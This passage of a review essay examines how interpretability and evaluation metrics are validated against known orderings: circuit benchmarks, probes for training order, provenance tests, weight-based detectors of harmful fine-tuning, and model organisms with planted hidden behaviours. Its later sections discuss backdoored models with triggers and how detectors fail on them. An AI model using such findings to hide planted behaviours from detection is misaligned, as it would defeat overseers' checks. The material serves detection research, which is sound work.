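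Faithfulness correlation fell by more than half when the background changed. The explanations are equally correct by construction in both sets of images, so a good metric should score them equally. Comparing its scores across datasets is therefore unsafe. The metrics work by altering parts of an image, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the drop to altered images that no longer resemble the training data. This is more of a problem with a textured background than a black one, because blacking out part of a texture creates a new pattern.

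The explanations may also not have been perfect. The path shows which pixels the tree used, but not how to divide the credit among them. The researchers derived their weights from the training data, whereas faithfulness correlation measures changes in a single prediction, so some of the shortfall from 1 may come from the weights. Replacing pixels on the path with pixels the tree never used would make an explanation worse under any reasonable weighting, and the study could then test whether the metric ranks the original above the altered version.

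Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, assumed that nobody has correct explanations for neural networks. They argued that researchers then can't test whether a metric is valid, but can test whether it is reliable. Their framework, MetaQuantus, disturbs either the input or the model's weights. If the disturbance is too small to change the predicted class, the metric's scores should stay much the same. If it is large enough to change the class, the scores should get worse. The final result averages four numbers between 0 and 1:

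- how similar the scores are after a small disturbance
- how often each explanation method keeps its rank after a small disturbance
- how different the scores are after a large disturbance
- how often the scores get worse after a large disturbance

On ImageNet photographs, faithfulness correlation scored 0.480, the lowest of ten metrics. Complexity scored 0.562 and sparseness 0.636, so the order is nearly the reverse of the one on the damaged curves. A metric that produced random numbers would average about 0.5 on three of the components and 1/3 on keeping the ranks of the three explanation methods. Its overall score would be about 0.46, so faithfulness correlation was barely more consistent than random numbers. A metric that gave everything the same score would get about 0.5, because it would score the maximum for stability and zero for reacting to large disturbances.

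The type of data may explain part of the conflict. Faithfulness correlation relies on random sets of inputs. Selbæk and Hammer used 50 sets for tables with at most 57 columns, so each column appeared in many of them. A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, so the score is likely to depend more on which pixels are drawn.

The two tests also require different behavior from a metric. Complexity ranked the explanation methods identically after every small disturbance, so it scored a perfect 1.000 on that component, but a metric can be stable without tracking accuracy. Large disturbances don't provide a clear reference ordering either. An explanation computed after scrambling a model's weights may describe the scrambled model accurately, so there is no firm reason to expect its faithfulness score to fall. Damaging the explanation while keeping the model fixed avoids this problem.

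### Networks with a known mechanism

Explanations of circuits describe what happens inside a network, so testing them requires networks whose workings researchers already know. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The program's writer knows which component carries out each step. The paper proposes testing interpretability tools on these networks, with the caveat that nobody is likely to compile a full language model.

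Compiled networks also look very different from trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and that each feature has its own direction instead of sharing space with others. They therefore trained more ordinary-looking networks to follow known programs.

Their method uses interchange interventions, in which a researcher runs a network on one input but replaces one component's activation with the one it would have had on another input. For example, a program might count the a's in a word and report whether the number is odd or even. "Banana" has three and "data" has two, so if the program processes "banana" but receives the count from "data", it should output "even". A network that follows the program should do the same when the researcher swaps the activation of its counting component, and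 training penalises it when it doesn't.

This leaves a loophole, because a component outside the intended circuit could also count letters and influence the answer. Gupta and colleagues closed it by adding a second penalty:

Σ Loss(y_b, output on b with component V taken from s)

Here b and s are two inputs, y_b is the correct answer for b, and V is any component outside the circuit. Swapping V must leave the answer correct. Components outside the circuit often affected the output without this penalty but had little effect with it.

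The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 small networks. The main evaluation used 16 of them to compare methods that search for circuits automatically. A known circuit divides a network's connections into those the program uses and those it doesn't, and the study used AUROC to score how well each method told the two groups apart.

ACDC, which intervenes on connections to find the ones that matter, beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask that switches components off (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC result was better than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing result about 74 percent of the time. An earlier comparison had found no significant difference between the two methods, but it relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which may be incomplete or wrong.

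ACDC did not differ significantly from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, a method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that the two are equally good, but their other results show that this doesn't follow. The gradient method also did not differ significantly from a version of subnetwork probing that masks connections. If both results meant equal quality, ACDC and that version would be equally good too, but ACDC was significantly better.

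The known circuits are also open to question. Gupta and colleagues found that only components in the circuit affected the output when they replaced activations with their average values, but that other components also affected it when they used zero instead. They note that this may mean the circuits are not entirely correct, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The second penalty also allows a component outside the circuit to add a constant to the output, because swapping activations between inputs would not change a constant. Whether such a component belongs to the circuit depends on how "circuit" is defined.

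### Damaged text

Metrics for machine-written text allow a more direct check on artificial orderings, because people have already rated many real translations, summaries and answers. These metrics compare a text with a reference text, for example by counting shared words. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) used language models to rewrite reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase (level 0) to severe fabrication (level 5).

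They then calculated two rank correlations for each metric. One, r_syn, is between its scores and the damage levels, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The other, r_hum, is between its scores and human ratings of real outputs. Finally, they correlated these two sets of results across metrics:

meta-correlation = ρ(r_hum, r_syn)

A value near 1 means that the artificial texts rank the metrics in nearly the same order as human ratings do. Three language models, each with and without worked examples in the prompt, produced these ranges:

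| Task | Lowest meta-correlation | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in Czech | 0.777 | 0.956 |
| Questions in Ukrainian | 0.605 | 0.821 |
| Reading comprehension in English (MOCHA) | 0.211 | 0.872 |
| Translation, Czech to Ukrainian | 0.794 | 0.945 |
| Translation, English to Czech | 0.276 | 0.491 |
| Translation, English to Icelandic | 0.269 | 0.513 |

For Czech questions, the artificial texts were a good substitute for human ratings, and the wording of the prompt made little difference. The high figures for Czech–Ukrainian translation are less impressive because one metric, ROUGE, discarded Cyrillic letters by default and failed on Ukrainian text. Any test would rank a broken metric near the bottom, which raises the agreement without showing that the test can separate working metrics. Eigler and colleagues acknowledge this. They also counted several settings of each metric as separate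 items, so part of the agreement may come from recognising families of similar metrics.

They attribute the weak English–Czech results to the high quality of modern systems, whose outputs are difficult to rank, and say that outputs in languages such as Icelandic are easier to rank because they vary more. But the average meta-correlation was about 0.38 for both Czech and Icelandic, so this can't be the whole explanation.

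The damage levels are also less certain than the noise levels in Selbæk and Hammer's curves, because noise can be added in exact amounts but a language model may do more or less damage than requested. Eigler and colleagues warn that the damage may be inconsistent in languages the model handles less well. The best model also varies by task. Qwen 3 without examples gave the best result for Czech questions and the worst for Icelandic translation, so a researcher with a new task would need some human ratings to know which model to trust.

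They consider circularity serious mainly when the same language model both damages and judges the texts, which didn't happen in their study. A weaker connection may still exist, because BLEURT, one of the metrics they tested, was trained partly on artificially damaged sentences and might therefore do better on damaged text than on the mistakes real systems make.

### From artificial cases to natural ones

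The main objection to all these tests is that a metric or method may succeed on artificial cases and fail on natural ones. This problem is hard to avoid with networks, because researchers can't be sure which algorithm a network learned unless they force it to learn a particular one, and then it may no longer resemble an ordinary network. Artificial feature dictionaries for SAEs raise the same problem.

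Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence that their networks are realistic. In one example, the weights had nearly the same distribution as those of a network trained normally on the same task, while the compiled network's weights did not. They also removed the components that ACDC rejected at different thresholds and measured the remaining accuracy. On 11 tasks, their networks' results followed those of normally trained networks more closely than the compiled networks' results did. But the normally trained networks were also small and each performed a single task, so these comparisons don't extend to language models. The accuracy comparison also relied on ACDC, one of the methods the benchmark ranks.

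Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the InterpBench networks, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every intervention test. Subnetwork probing and the simplest form of attribution patching both depend on gradients, so ACDC's advantage over them may partly reflect how the networks were trained. This weakens the claim that InterpBench is a worst-case test and that a method that fails on it will also fail on large language models. A method that failed only because the gradients were unusually small might work on a network with ordinary ones.

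Results on language models only partly agree with InterpBench's ranking. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, found that attribution and mask-learning methods were the best at locating circuits. On InterpBench, one attribution method was among the leaders, but the mask-learning methods did worse than ACDC. The benchmarks measure somewhat different things. MIB scores a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the model's behaviour, averaged over circuits of different sizes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition on MIB, reports that entries were particularly successful when they combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable effects. Different circuits can be equally faithful, so success on MIB doesn't show that a method found the circuit the model uses, and the disagreement doesn't show that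 InterpBench's ranking is wrong.

For text metrics, how well the artificial ordering works depends on the task. It worked well for Czech questions but poorly for translation into Czech. One likely reason is that heavy damage is easier to detect than the differences between two good translations. Weaker damage would make the test more realistic but the true order less certain, because a small change to a sentence may not make it worse.

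Failures on artificial cases may carry over more reliably than successes. Selbæk and Hammer argue that if a metric ranks a shuffled explanation above an intact one, it isn't measuring faithfulness, regardless of how the test relates to the other metrics. Their argument is convincing for infidelity as they used it. But if the failure came from applying infidelity to contributions instead of slopes, it would not count against using the metric on explanations made of slopes.

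## Models altered by a known amount or in a known order

Researchers can alter a model by known amounts, just as they can damage an explanation by known amounts. They can give one model more training in a behaviour than another, or teach a model one set of facts before another. They then know the order because they chose it, whereas with natural checkpoints they have to assume that the construct grew over time.

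Choosing the order at random also makes misleading coincidences unlikely, and researchers can calculate how unlikely. Suppose a researcher teaches a model two groups of invented names, one after the other. If the harder names all happened to come second, a metric that responded only to difficulty would seem to detect training order. Random assignment doesn't remove the side effects of the training itself, however. A model given more harmful training may also write shorter answers, and a metric of answer length would then recover the order perfectly. Random assignment can show that the training changed the score, but researchers still need controls to find out which effect the metric responds to.

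### Which facts came first

In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a language model's activations carry information about when it learned something. In questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, they replaced each name with a random string such as "sjdhf", so that the model couldn't use what it had already learned about them. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on one group after another, with five passes through each group's data. Then they recorded the model's activations on a new type of question, such as what "sjdhf" means.

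The researchers averaged the activations for each of the six groups, and these averages lay in training order along one direction. They found the direction by subtracting the sixth group's average from the first's. This puts those two groups far apart but doesn't determine the order of the other four, which would fall in order between them by chance once in 24 times. They calculated the direction from two training runs, and it also ordered the groups correctly in two other runs with different names.

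Averages can hide a lot of overlap, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained probes to tell early names from late ones. On names they had not been trained on, the probes distinguished the first group from the sixth with over 90 percent accuracy, but they were less accurate for neighbouring groups. Accuracy fell to chance, 50 percent, when the model had no fine-tuning, when it trained on all six groups mixed together from the start, and when the researchers shuffled the probe's labels. The groups therefore didn't differ before fine-tuning in a way that the probes could detect.

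The probes might still have detected something simpler than training order, such as greater confidence about recent names. Krasheninnikov and colleagues listed 13 statistics the probes might have used instead. Six described the activations, including their size and largest value, and seven described the model's output, including its entropy. Using a model trained in only two stages, they sorted the names into bins by all six activation statistics at once, then discarded names until every bin held equal numbers from each stage. They did the same separately with the seven output statistics. The balanced statistics give a probe trained on the remaining names little help in telling the two stages apart.

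Balancing discards data, which also makes a probe less accurate, so the researchers compared each balanced probe with one trained on a random selection of the same size. Balancing made a noticeable difference at only two of the last ten token positions. At one position, early and late activations had the same average size, yet probes were about 70 percent accurate. This is good evidence against the simplest alternative explanations, but the researchers balanced activation and output statistics separately, so a combination of them could still explain the accuracy. Accuracy fell by several percentage points at most positions when they balanced measures of how certain and varied the model's continuations were.

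When fine-tuned to say which stage a name came from, the two-stage model was right for 79.8 percent of names left out of the fine-tuning. The model can therefore use this information when trained to report it, but this doesn't show that it normally does.

The training order is certain, but "recency" is only an approximate name for what the probes measure. When the researchers trained the model on one group again as a seventh stage, that group moved to the most recent end, so the direction doesn't represent first exposure. Giving a group 15 passes instead of five also moved it towards the recent end, so the amount of training matters too. After 30 further passes through all six groups mixed together, every group was equally recent, but their averages were still in the original order and probes could tell the first from the sixth with about 63 percent accuracy.

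This signal could also mislead tests of other probes. If a researcher plants false facts by fine-tuning and compares them with true facts from the model's original training, every false fact is also recently learned. A probe that detected only recency could then appear to detect falsehood. The researcher could catch this by also planting some new true facts, which such a probe would mislabel as false.

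### An exact test from shuffled data

Developers usually shuffle their training data, so a random order often exists already. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this order to test whether one model derives from another. The test relies on the fact that language models memorize texts from late in training slightly better than earlier ones.

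Suppose Alice suspects that Bob's model is a fine-tuned copy of hers. She takes a sample of her training texts, finds the probability that Bob's model gives each one, and calculates

φ = ρ(log-probability of each text, position of that text in Alice's training)

where ρ is Spearman's correlation. If Bob started from her model, the later texts should tend to have slightly higher probabilities.

Some texts are easier to predict than others, but Alice shuffled them, so the easy ones were no more likely to come late than early. If Bob's model is independent of her training run, the shuffle can't have affected its probabilities, and any other order was as likely to produce a high φ as the one she drew. So she can reshuffle the positions many times and calculate a p-value as in the dead salmon comparison, using reshuffled orders instead of random networks.

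The shuffle makes every order equally likely, whatever the texts contain and however Bob trained his model, so that p-value is reliable here. It would be unreliable for a series of checkpoints, where a quantity can drift over the course of training. In practice, Kuditipudi and colleagues calculate p from a standard distribution that closely matches the reshuffled results in large samples.

They tested over 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia or OLMo, two families with public training data, and p was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The p-values were so small because the tests used up to a million texts. The correlations were usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1 even for the original models, but because of the shuffle, an unnoticed trend can't explain even correlations this small. They also checked a separate Pythia model that had trained on nearly the same texts in a different order,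 and its correlation was near zero.

The test also contradicted the documentation for Pythia-2.8b-deduped, which was supposedly trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates. The model's probabilities followed the training order of the version with duplicates (p around 10⁻⁶⁰), so the developers very probably used that version instead.

Methods that recover family trees by comparing outputs can mistake shared training data for descent. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models with similar data can behave more alike than a model and its actual descendant. Their test avoids this error because two developers who shuffle the same data separately get unrelated orders. However, a low p-value shows only that Bob's model depends on Alice's training run. For example, he might have trained on text her model wrote instead of starting from its weights. A high p-value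 doesn't prove independence either. Three of the small Pythia derivatives gave weak results after fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict the original training data.

### Known shares of harmful data

A researcher can also vary how much of the training data shows a behaviour. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, fine-tuned four open models on sets of 100 examples. A chosen share of each set consisted of harmful requests with compliant answers, and the rest were ordinary tasks. They used 19 shares from 0 to 100 percent and trained ten copies of each model at every share.

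Their detector reads only the change in a model's weights, ΔW. They first trained separate reference copies on one kind of data each: harmful compliance, refusals, or ordinary tasks. Let μ_C be the average weight change from harmful compliance and μ_N the average for the two harmless kinds, weighted equally. The detector finds the best fit

ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

with neither coefficient below zero, and the score is γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N). If the fit gives 0.3 and 0.9, for example, the score is 0.25.

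The table shows how the score correlates with the harmful share, and with how often four standard attacks got harmful answers from a separate group of fine-tuned models. The last column gives the partial correlation, controlling for the kind of training data and the number of training steps.

| Model | Harmful share | Attack success | Attack success, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.988 | 0.931 | 0.52 |
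| Mistral-7B | 0.986 | 0.716 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.987 | 0.887 | 0.31 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.992 | 0.854 | 0.30 |

The score followed the harmful share almost perfectly on all four. But a larger share also means more harmful requests, so a metric that responded only to the topic of the requests would pass too. Bao and colleagues therefore trained matched pairs of models on the same requests in the same order, one with compliant answers and the other with refusals. The score rose with the share in the compliant models, but stayed much lower in the refusal models and generally fell. It separated the matched groups with an AUROC of 0.998 at a share of 5 percent and 0.843 at 1 percent.

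The detector might also have relied on features of the particular datasets used for its reference copies. To test this, the researchers took the harmful requests for the reference and test models from different datasets. Each test had 20 models, five at each of four shares. Because of these ties, the highest possible Spearman correlation is 0.969. Six of the eight tests reached this maximum, which means the detector ordered the shares perfectly, and the other two gave 0.938 and 0.791.

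Bao and colleagues varied the size of the training set from 50 to 200 examples and found that the score barely changed when the share of harmful data was fixed. They conclude that the score reflects this share more than cumulative exposure to harmful data. Their experiment separates the share from the number of different harmful examples, but not from the amount of harmful training, because every run had 100 steps with a batch size of 16. Each model therefore processed roughly 1,600 examples, including repeats, and at a share of 20 percent, about 320 of them were harmful regardless of the size of the set.

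The amount of training also differs from the strength of the behaviour a model acquires. Across all the models in the attack tests, higher scores went with higher attack success rates, but much of this correlation came from comparing harmful with harmless training. With the kind of data and number of steps held constant, the correlation was moderate for Llama, weaker for Qwen and OLMo, and slightly negative for Mistral, which may be noise. The score is a good guide to which models had harmful training, but it is much less reliable for predicting which of two similarly trained models is easier to misuse.

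Halving a weight change halves both coefficients in the formula, so the score stays the same. If someone kept only a hundredth of the change from harmful training, the model would probably behave almost like the original, but its score would be as high as with the full change.

The detector failed more seriously on backdoored models, whose harmful training examples taught them to write toxic text only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. When half the training examples were harmful, the trigger worked at least 99.7 percent of the time. Yet when the share of harmful examples was 25 or 50 percent, the original detector scored every backdoored model below the clean ones. Adding reference copies with the backdoor raised its overall AUROC from 0.232 to 0.721, but AUROC still didn't rise steadily with the share. It was 0.625 at 1 percent, where the backdoor mostly didn't work yet, 0.750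 at 5 percent and 0.692 at 50 percent. These differences are uncertain because there were only four backdoored test models per share for each base model, but the near-perfect ordering for ordinary harmful compliance clearly didn't carry over to backdoor training.

### Planted behaviours

A model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. Researchers use model organisms to test detection methods because they already know what the methods should find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined how much the results depend on how the behaviour was trained into the model. They trained 61 organisms from two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1b. Each organism had one of three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations.

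The researchers used seven training methods, which relied on example conversations, documents describing the behaviour, or pairs of answers with one marked as preferred. The most realistic method worked the behaviour into the preference data that OLMo's developers had originally used. The researchers used different learning rates and amounts of data so that model organisms with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Nearly all were within 6 percentage points of the realistic version.

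The organisms still differed greatly in how easily four detection methods could identify their behaviour. One method, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The realistic organisms were usually among the hardest for activation oracles and for steering. Activation oracles were right 10.8 percent of the time on the realistic organisms and 16.3 percent on organisms that learned from the outputs of other organisms, compared with 41.1 percent on all the organisms trained directly.

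Random variation in training doesn't seem to explain the differences between training methods. Szablewski and colleagues trained the cake organisms on the same data in three different orders, and detection scores changed far less than they did between training methods. However, the detection methods found little in the cake organisms, so this result may not hold for behaviours that are easier to detect. Generating new training data for the submarine behaviour usually lowered detection scores, even when the training method was the same and the models showed the behaviour at a similar rate.

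Changing the base model could also change which training method gave the most detectable organisms. The rankings for Italian food were similar on OLMo and Gemma, but those for cake baking differed substantially. Adding unrelated training data did not reliably hide a behaviour. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

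A graded test of a detector should keep the base model, training method and source of data constant. Otherwise a weak behaviour planted in an easily detected way could score above a strong one planted differently, and the detector would seem to have the order wrong. If the stronger behaviours were the ones planted in the easily detected way, the detector could seem to have the order right even if it didn't respond to strength. Szablewski and colleagues didn't train the same behaviour at several strengths, so their results can't show whether any of the four detection methods gives stronger behaviours higher scores. The behaviours that appeared more often were easier to detect, but they also differed in content.

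### Damage to the rest of the model

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, give a possible reason for some of this variation, which is that planting a behaviour can damage a model in other ways. Two of the cake organisms showed the behaviour at the same rate, about 71 percent, but one answered ordinary questions normally and the other repeated itself. Wang, Bau and Wallace propose checking an organism against the original model on several criteria:

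- whether it shows the behaviour when it should, and not when the trigger is absent
- whether it keeps its general knowledge, measured by MMLU
- whether it still converses well, measured by a language-model judge
- whether the judge can tell its written reasoning from the original model's
- whether its activations on unrelated text give the behaviour away

Each of the last four gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means no detectable difference from the original. For written reasoning, the score is 2(1 − d), capped at 1, where d is the fraction of the time that the judge identifies the right model. If the judge is right 75 percent of the time, the score is 0.5.

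On 19 of the Lottery organisms, they compared these criteria with results from the logit lens, which translates activations into the words they would lead the model to predict. The lens revealed the behaviour more clearly in organisms that more closely resembled the original model, with rank correlations of 0.76 for MMLU, 0.61 for conversation quality and 0.58 for the naturalness of the reasoning. This seems to conflict with the finding that realistic training makes behaviours harder to detect. But that finding was clearest for activation oracles and steering, and the realistic organisms with the Italian-food behaviour were an exception to it on the logit lens.

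These correlations should be interpreted cautiously because they pool organisms with three different behaviours. Suppose the cake organisms all had low MMLU scores and were hard to read, while the Italian-food organisms had high scores and were easy to read. The overall correlation would be strong even if MMLU scores were unrelated to readability among organisms with the same behaviour. To remove this effect, one can subtract each behaviour's average from both quantities and correlate what remains.

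The three correlations should also be corrected for the number of tests. Four criteria and two detection methods make at least eight possible correlations, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of about 0.006 or less. If the 19 organisms were independent, the p-values would be about 0.0002 for MMLU, which passes easily, 0.006 for conversation quality, which is borderline, and 0.009 for reasoning, which fails.

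In another experiment in the same paper, Wang and colleagues took 80 existing organisms, each with a hidden rule for making a decision such as whether to buy a car, and trained a new version of each with the same rule. They compared the change in each criterion with the change in how well nine tools helped to recover the rule. The logit lens tended to improve most where general knowledge and conversation had improved most. Comparing two versions of the same organism removes any fixed differences between the rules, so this is better evidence than the pooled correlations. But the retraining changed many things at once, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the criteria themselves cause the difference.

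Their medical organisms, which had a planted bias about a patient's gender, age or race, show how much the relationship can depend on the behaviour. A variant of the logit lens revealed less of the gender bias in organisms that conversed better (correlation −0.40), but more of the race bias in organisms with better medical accuracy (0.49). These results use different criteria, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they rule out a general rule that undamaged organisms are easier to read. The reported p-values, 0.002 and below 0.01, are probably too low, because many of the 163 organisms were versions of the same trained model.

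Wang and colleagues made those versions by merging, which moves a trained model part of the way back towards the original:

W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_trained

Here q = 1 gives the fully trained model and q = 0 the original. Merging often undid damage without removing the behaviour. In one organism with the age bias, the rate of biased answers stayed between 0.72 and 0.76 as q was reduced from 1 to 0.8, a difference of at most two answers on the 50-question test set. The rate fell below the researchers' minimum only at q = 0.6 or lower.

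Merged models would make a convenient graded test because q is known exactly and the planted behaviour, base model and training data stay the same. But q orders the models by the size of the weight change, not by the strength of the behaviour. If a detector's score fell steadily between q = 1 and q = 0.8, it might be responding only to the weight change, or to a weakening of the behaviour too small to measure with 50 questions. To tell which, a researcher would need to measure how often the behaviour occurs at each value of q, using many more questions, and use those rates as the reference ordering.

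## Orderings from human judgement and from model behaviour

Rates of model behaviour and people's ratings of a translation are both measurements, so they contain errors, unlike an amount of noise that a researcher adds to a curve. However, they are often closer to what people want a metric to measure than anything a researcher can construct.

### Similar representations and similar behaviour

Researchers often want to know whether two networks, or two layers of one network, represent their inputs in similar ways. They run the same inputs through both and get two tables of activations, A and B, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input. A similarity metric reduces the two tables to one number. The popular metrics disagree even about whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. In 2021, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding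 Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, concentrated on three metrics:

- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the neurons in A and another in B that rise and fall together as closely as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, unrelated to the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. In the version tested, PWCCA, pairs that account for more of A's activity get more weight.
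- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) records how similar each network makes every pair of inputs, then compares the two sets of similarities. The distance is 1 − ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ ‖BBᵀ‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.
- Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates A to match B as closely as possible and adds up the squared differences that remain, min ‖B − RA‖² over all rotations R.

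The CKA, Procrustes and CCA distances are sensitive to different changes in a representation. Suppose a representation has one direction of strength 10 and 20 directions of strength 1, and a researcher deletes the 20 weak directions, which hold a sixth of the variance. The CKA distance is only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because CKA depends on the fourth power of each direction's strength, which is 10,000 for the strong direction and 1 for each weak one. The Procrustes distance, after scaling both representations to the same size, is 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 2. If the researcher had instead stretched the weak directions fivefold, the CCA distance would be zero, because stretching doesn't affect a correlation.

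Ding and colleagues began with two intuitive tests. One was for specificity, which requires a metric to give a small distance between matching layers of networks that differ only in random seed. PWCCA failed this test on BERT, where it put layer 7 of one network further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did much better, and Procrustes could distinguish a change of layer from a change of seed once the layers were four or five apart.

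A sensitive metric should give a large distance when a representation loses important information. The researchers deleted principal components (the main directions of variation) from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. For each metric, they noted when the distance exceeded its usual value between seeds and how accurately a probe could still classify film reviews at that point. The probe's accuracy was 80 percent before any deletion, and guessing gives 50 percent.

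| Metric | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

These tests assume that networks trained with different seeds are essentially the same, which is only partly true. When researchers fine-tuned one BERT model 100 times with different seeds, the copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent on HANS, a set of sentence pairs whose shared words suggest the wrong answer. A metric that distinguishes these copies may therefore be detecting a real difference.

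Ding and colleagues therefore replaced the intuitions with measured behaviour. From a set of representations they took the one with the highest accuracy, A, as the point of comparison. For every other representation B they computed the difference in accuracy, |f(A) − f(B)|, and the metric's distance, d(A, B), and then correlated the two. The accuracy f came either from a probe on the representation or from the whole network on data unlike its training data. These are the Spearman correlations for language models:

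| What varies | Accuracy used as reference | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and seed | Probe, question answering | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Layer and seed | Probe, film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and seed | Probe, film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Both training seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
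| Both training seeds | Numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

The high correlations in the first two rows are weaker evidence than they look. Probe accuracy changes a lot with depth, so a metric that responded only to depth might also have done well. The HANS result is better evidence, although its correlations are lower, because the researchers compared networks one layer at a time, so depth can't explain the agreement, and because the metrics used only activations on ordinary sentences. No metric did well in the last two rows, possibly because accuracy varied less between those networks than it did on HANS.

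Procrustes came first or second in every row, which is why Ding and colleagues recommend it as a foundation for new metrics. It averaged 0.58, modestly ahead of CKA at 0.56 and PWCCA at 0.54. On image classifiers, CKA was slightly ahead on average by Spearman's correlation and Procrustes by Kendall's. The benchmarks contain 30,480 examples, but 26,600 of them come from 100 image classifiers, each counted once for every combination of 14 layers and 19 ways of corrupting the test images.

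### A broader set of tests

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, tested 24 similarity metrics on networks for images, text and graphs (linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Two of their six tests use behaviour as the reference, and the other four use orderings by construction. Three of those four each vary one aspect of training (the share of random labels, the planted shortcut or the amount of altered data). Networks trained in the same way should then be more similar to each other than to networks trained differently. In the last test, neighbouring layers should be more similar than distant ones.

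Procrustes consistently ranked in the top half, which supports the earlier recommendation. But no metric did well in every domain. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. *From Layers to Networks*, a 2026 study that tests new metrics on the same benchmark, also calls performance "very task-dependent".

Small choices also affected the scores, so a result for Procrustes applies only to the version tested. The benchmark includes two versions that differ only in whether they first scale the representations to the same size. The scaled version scored 0.49 at telling apart BERT models trained with different shares of random labels, while the unscaled version scored 0.86, where 1 is perfect. On one set of graph networks, the scaled version had a correlation of 0.63 with differences in output, and the unscaled version had a correlation of −0.18.

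ReSi also shows that difference in accuracy is a crude reference. Two classifiers that are each right 90 percent of the time have the same accuracy, but if they never make a mistake on the same input, they disagree on 20 percent of inputs. Klabunde and colleagues therefore compared networks' outputs input by input as well. For BERT on film reviews, only two of the 24 metrics had a significant positive correlation with the difference in accuracy, and six had a significant negative one. Fourteen had a significant positive correlation with the difference in output probabilities. Some of the failures in Ding and colleagues' hardest tests, which used accuracy, may therefore be due to the reference rather than the metrics.

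The constructed groups are also imperfect references, because two networks may memorise random labels in different ways. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tests whether similarity metrics separate families of models, and acknowledges that the expected grouping is based on human intuition. Models from different families sometimes learn similar representations, and a good metric should then group them together.

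### Behaviour is not mechanism

A more basic objection, which Klabunde and colleagues concede, is that two networks can behave identically for different reasons. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) offers evidence that this is common. Dissimilar representations often supported nearly equal accuracy, although the probability of nearly equal accuracy approached 1 as similarity approached its maximum.

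Behaviour can still serve as a reference if researchers treat the two kinds of mismatch differently. A metric that assigns almost no distance to representations supporting very different behaviour has probably missed a difference between them, unless the behavioural difference arises in a later layer. A large distance between networks that behave alike may be correct. Rank correlation treats both mismatches as errors, so even a perfect metric could score well below 1.

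Whether two networks behave alike also depends on the inputs used to test them. The BERT copies looked interchangeable until researchers tested them on HANS. More varied tests can reveal more differences, but they can't establish that two networks use the same mechanism, which requires interventions inside the networks, like the swapped activations in InterpBench. Agreement with behaviour supports only the claim that a metric detects differences that affect what the networks do.

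### How people rank translation systems

The longest-running use of human judgement as a reference is in machine translation. Each year WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, collects human judgements of competing translation systems and uses them to test automatic metrics of translation quality. The 2026 edition covers 21 language pairs (WMT, 2026). Annotators mark errors in each translation and grade them as major if they confuse or misrepresent the message, or minor if they leave it intact, as an awkward phrase does. The protocol is called *Contrastive ESA* (2026) because annotators evaluate several translations at once. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the resulting data include 102,060 annotated items and 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems.

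In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, Kocmi (2026) also announced that people would evaluate every system, with no automatic metric filtering the list first. Filtering would have made the reference depend partly on the kind of metric under test. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that a ranking by automatic metrics may favour systems that generate several translations and use a quality metric to pick one. The preliminary ranking used automatic metrics, and the organisers said that the human ranking would replace it.

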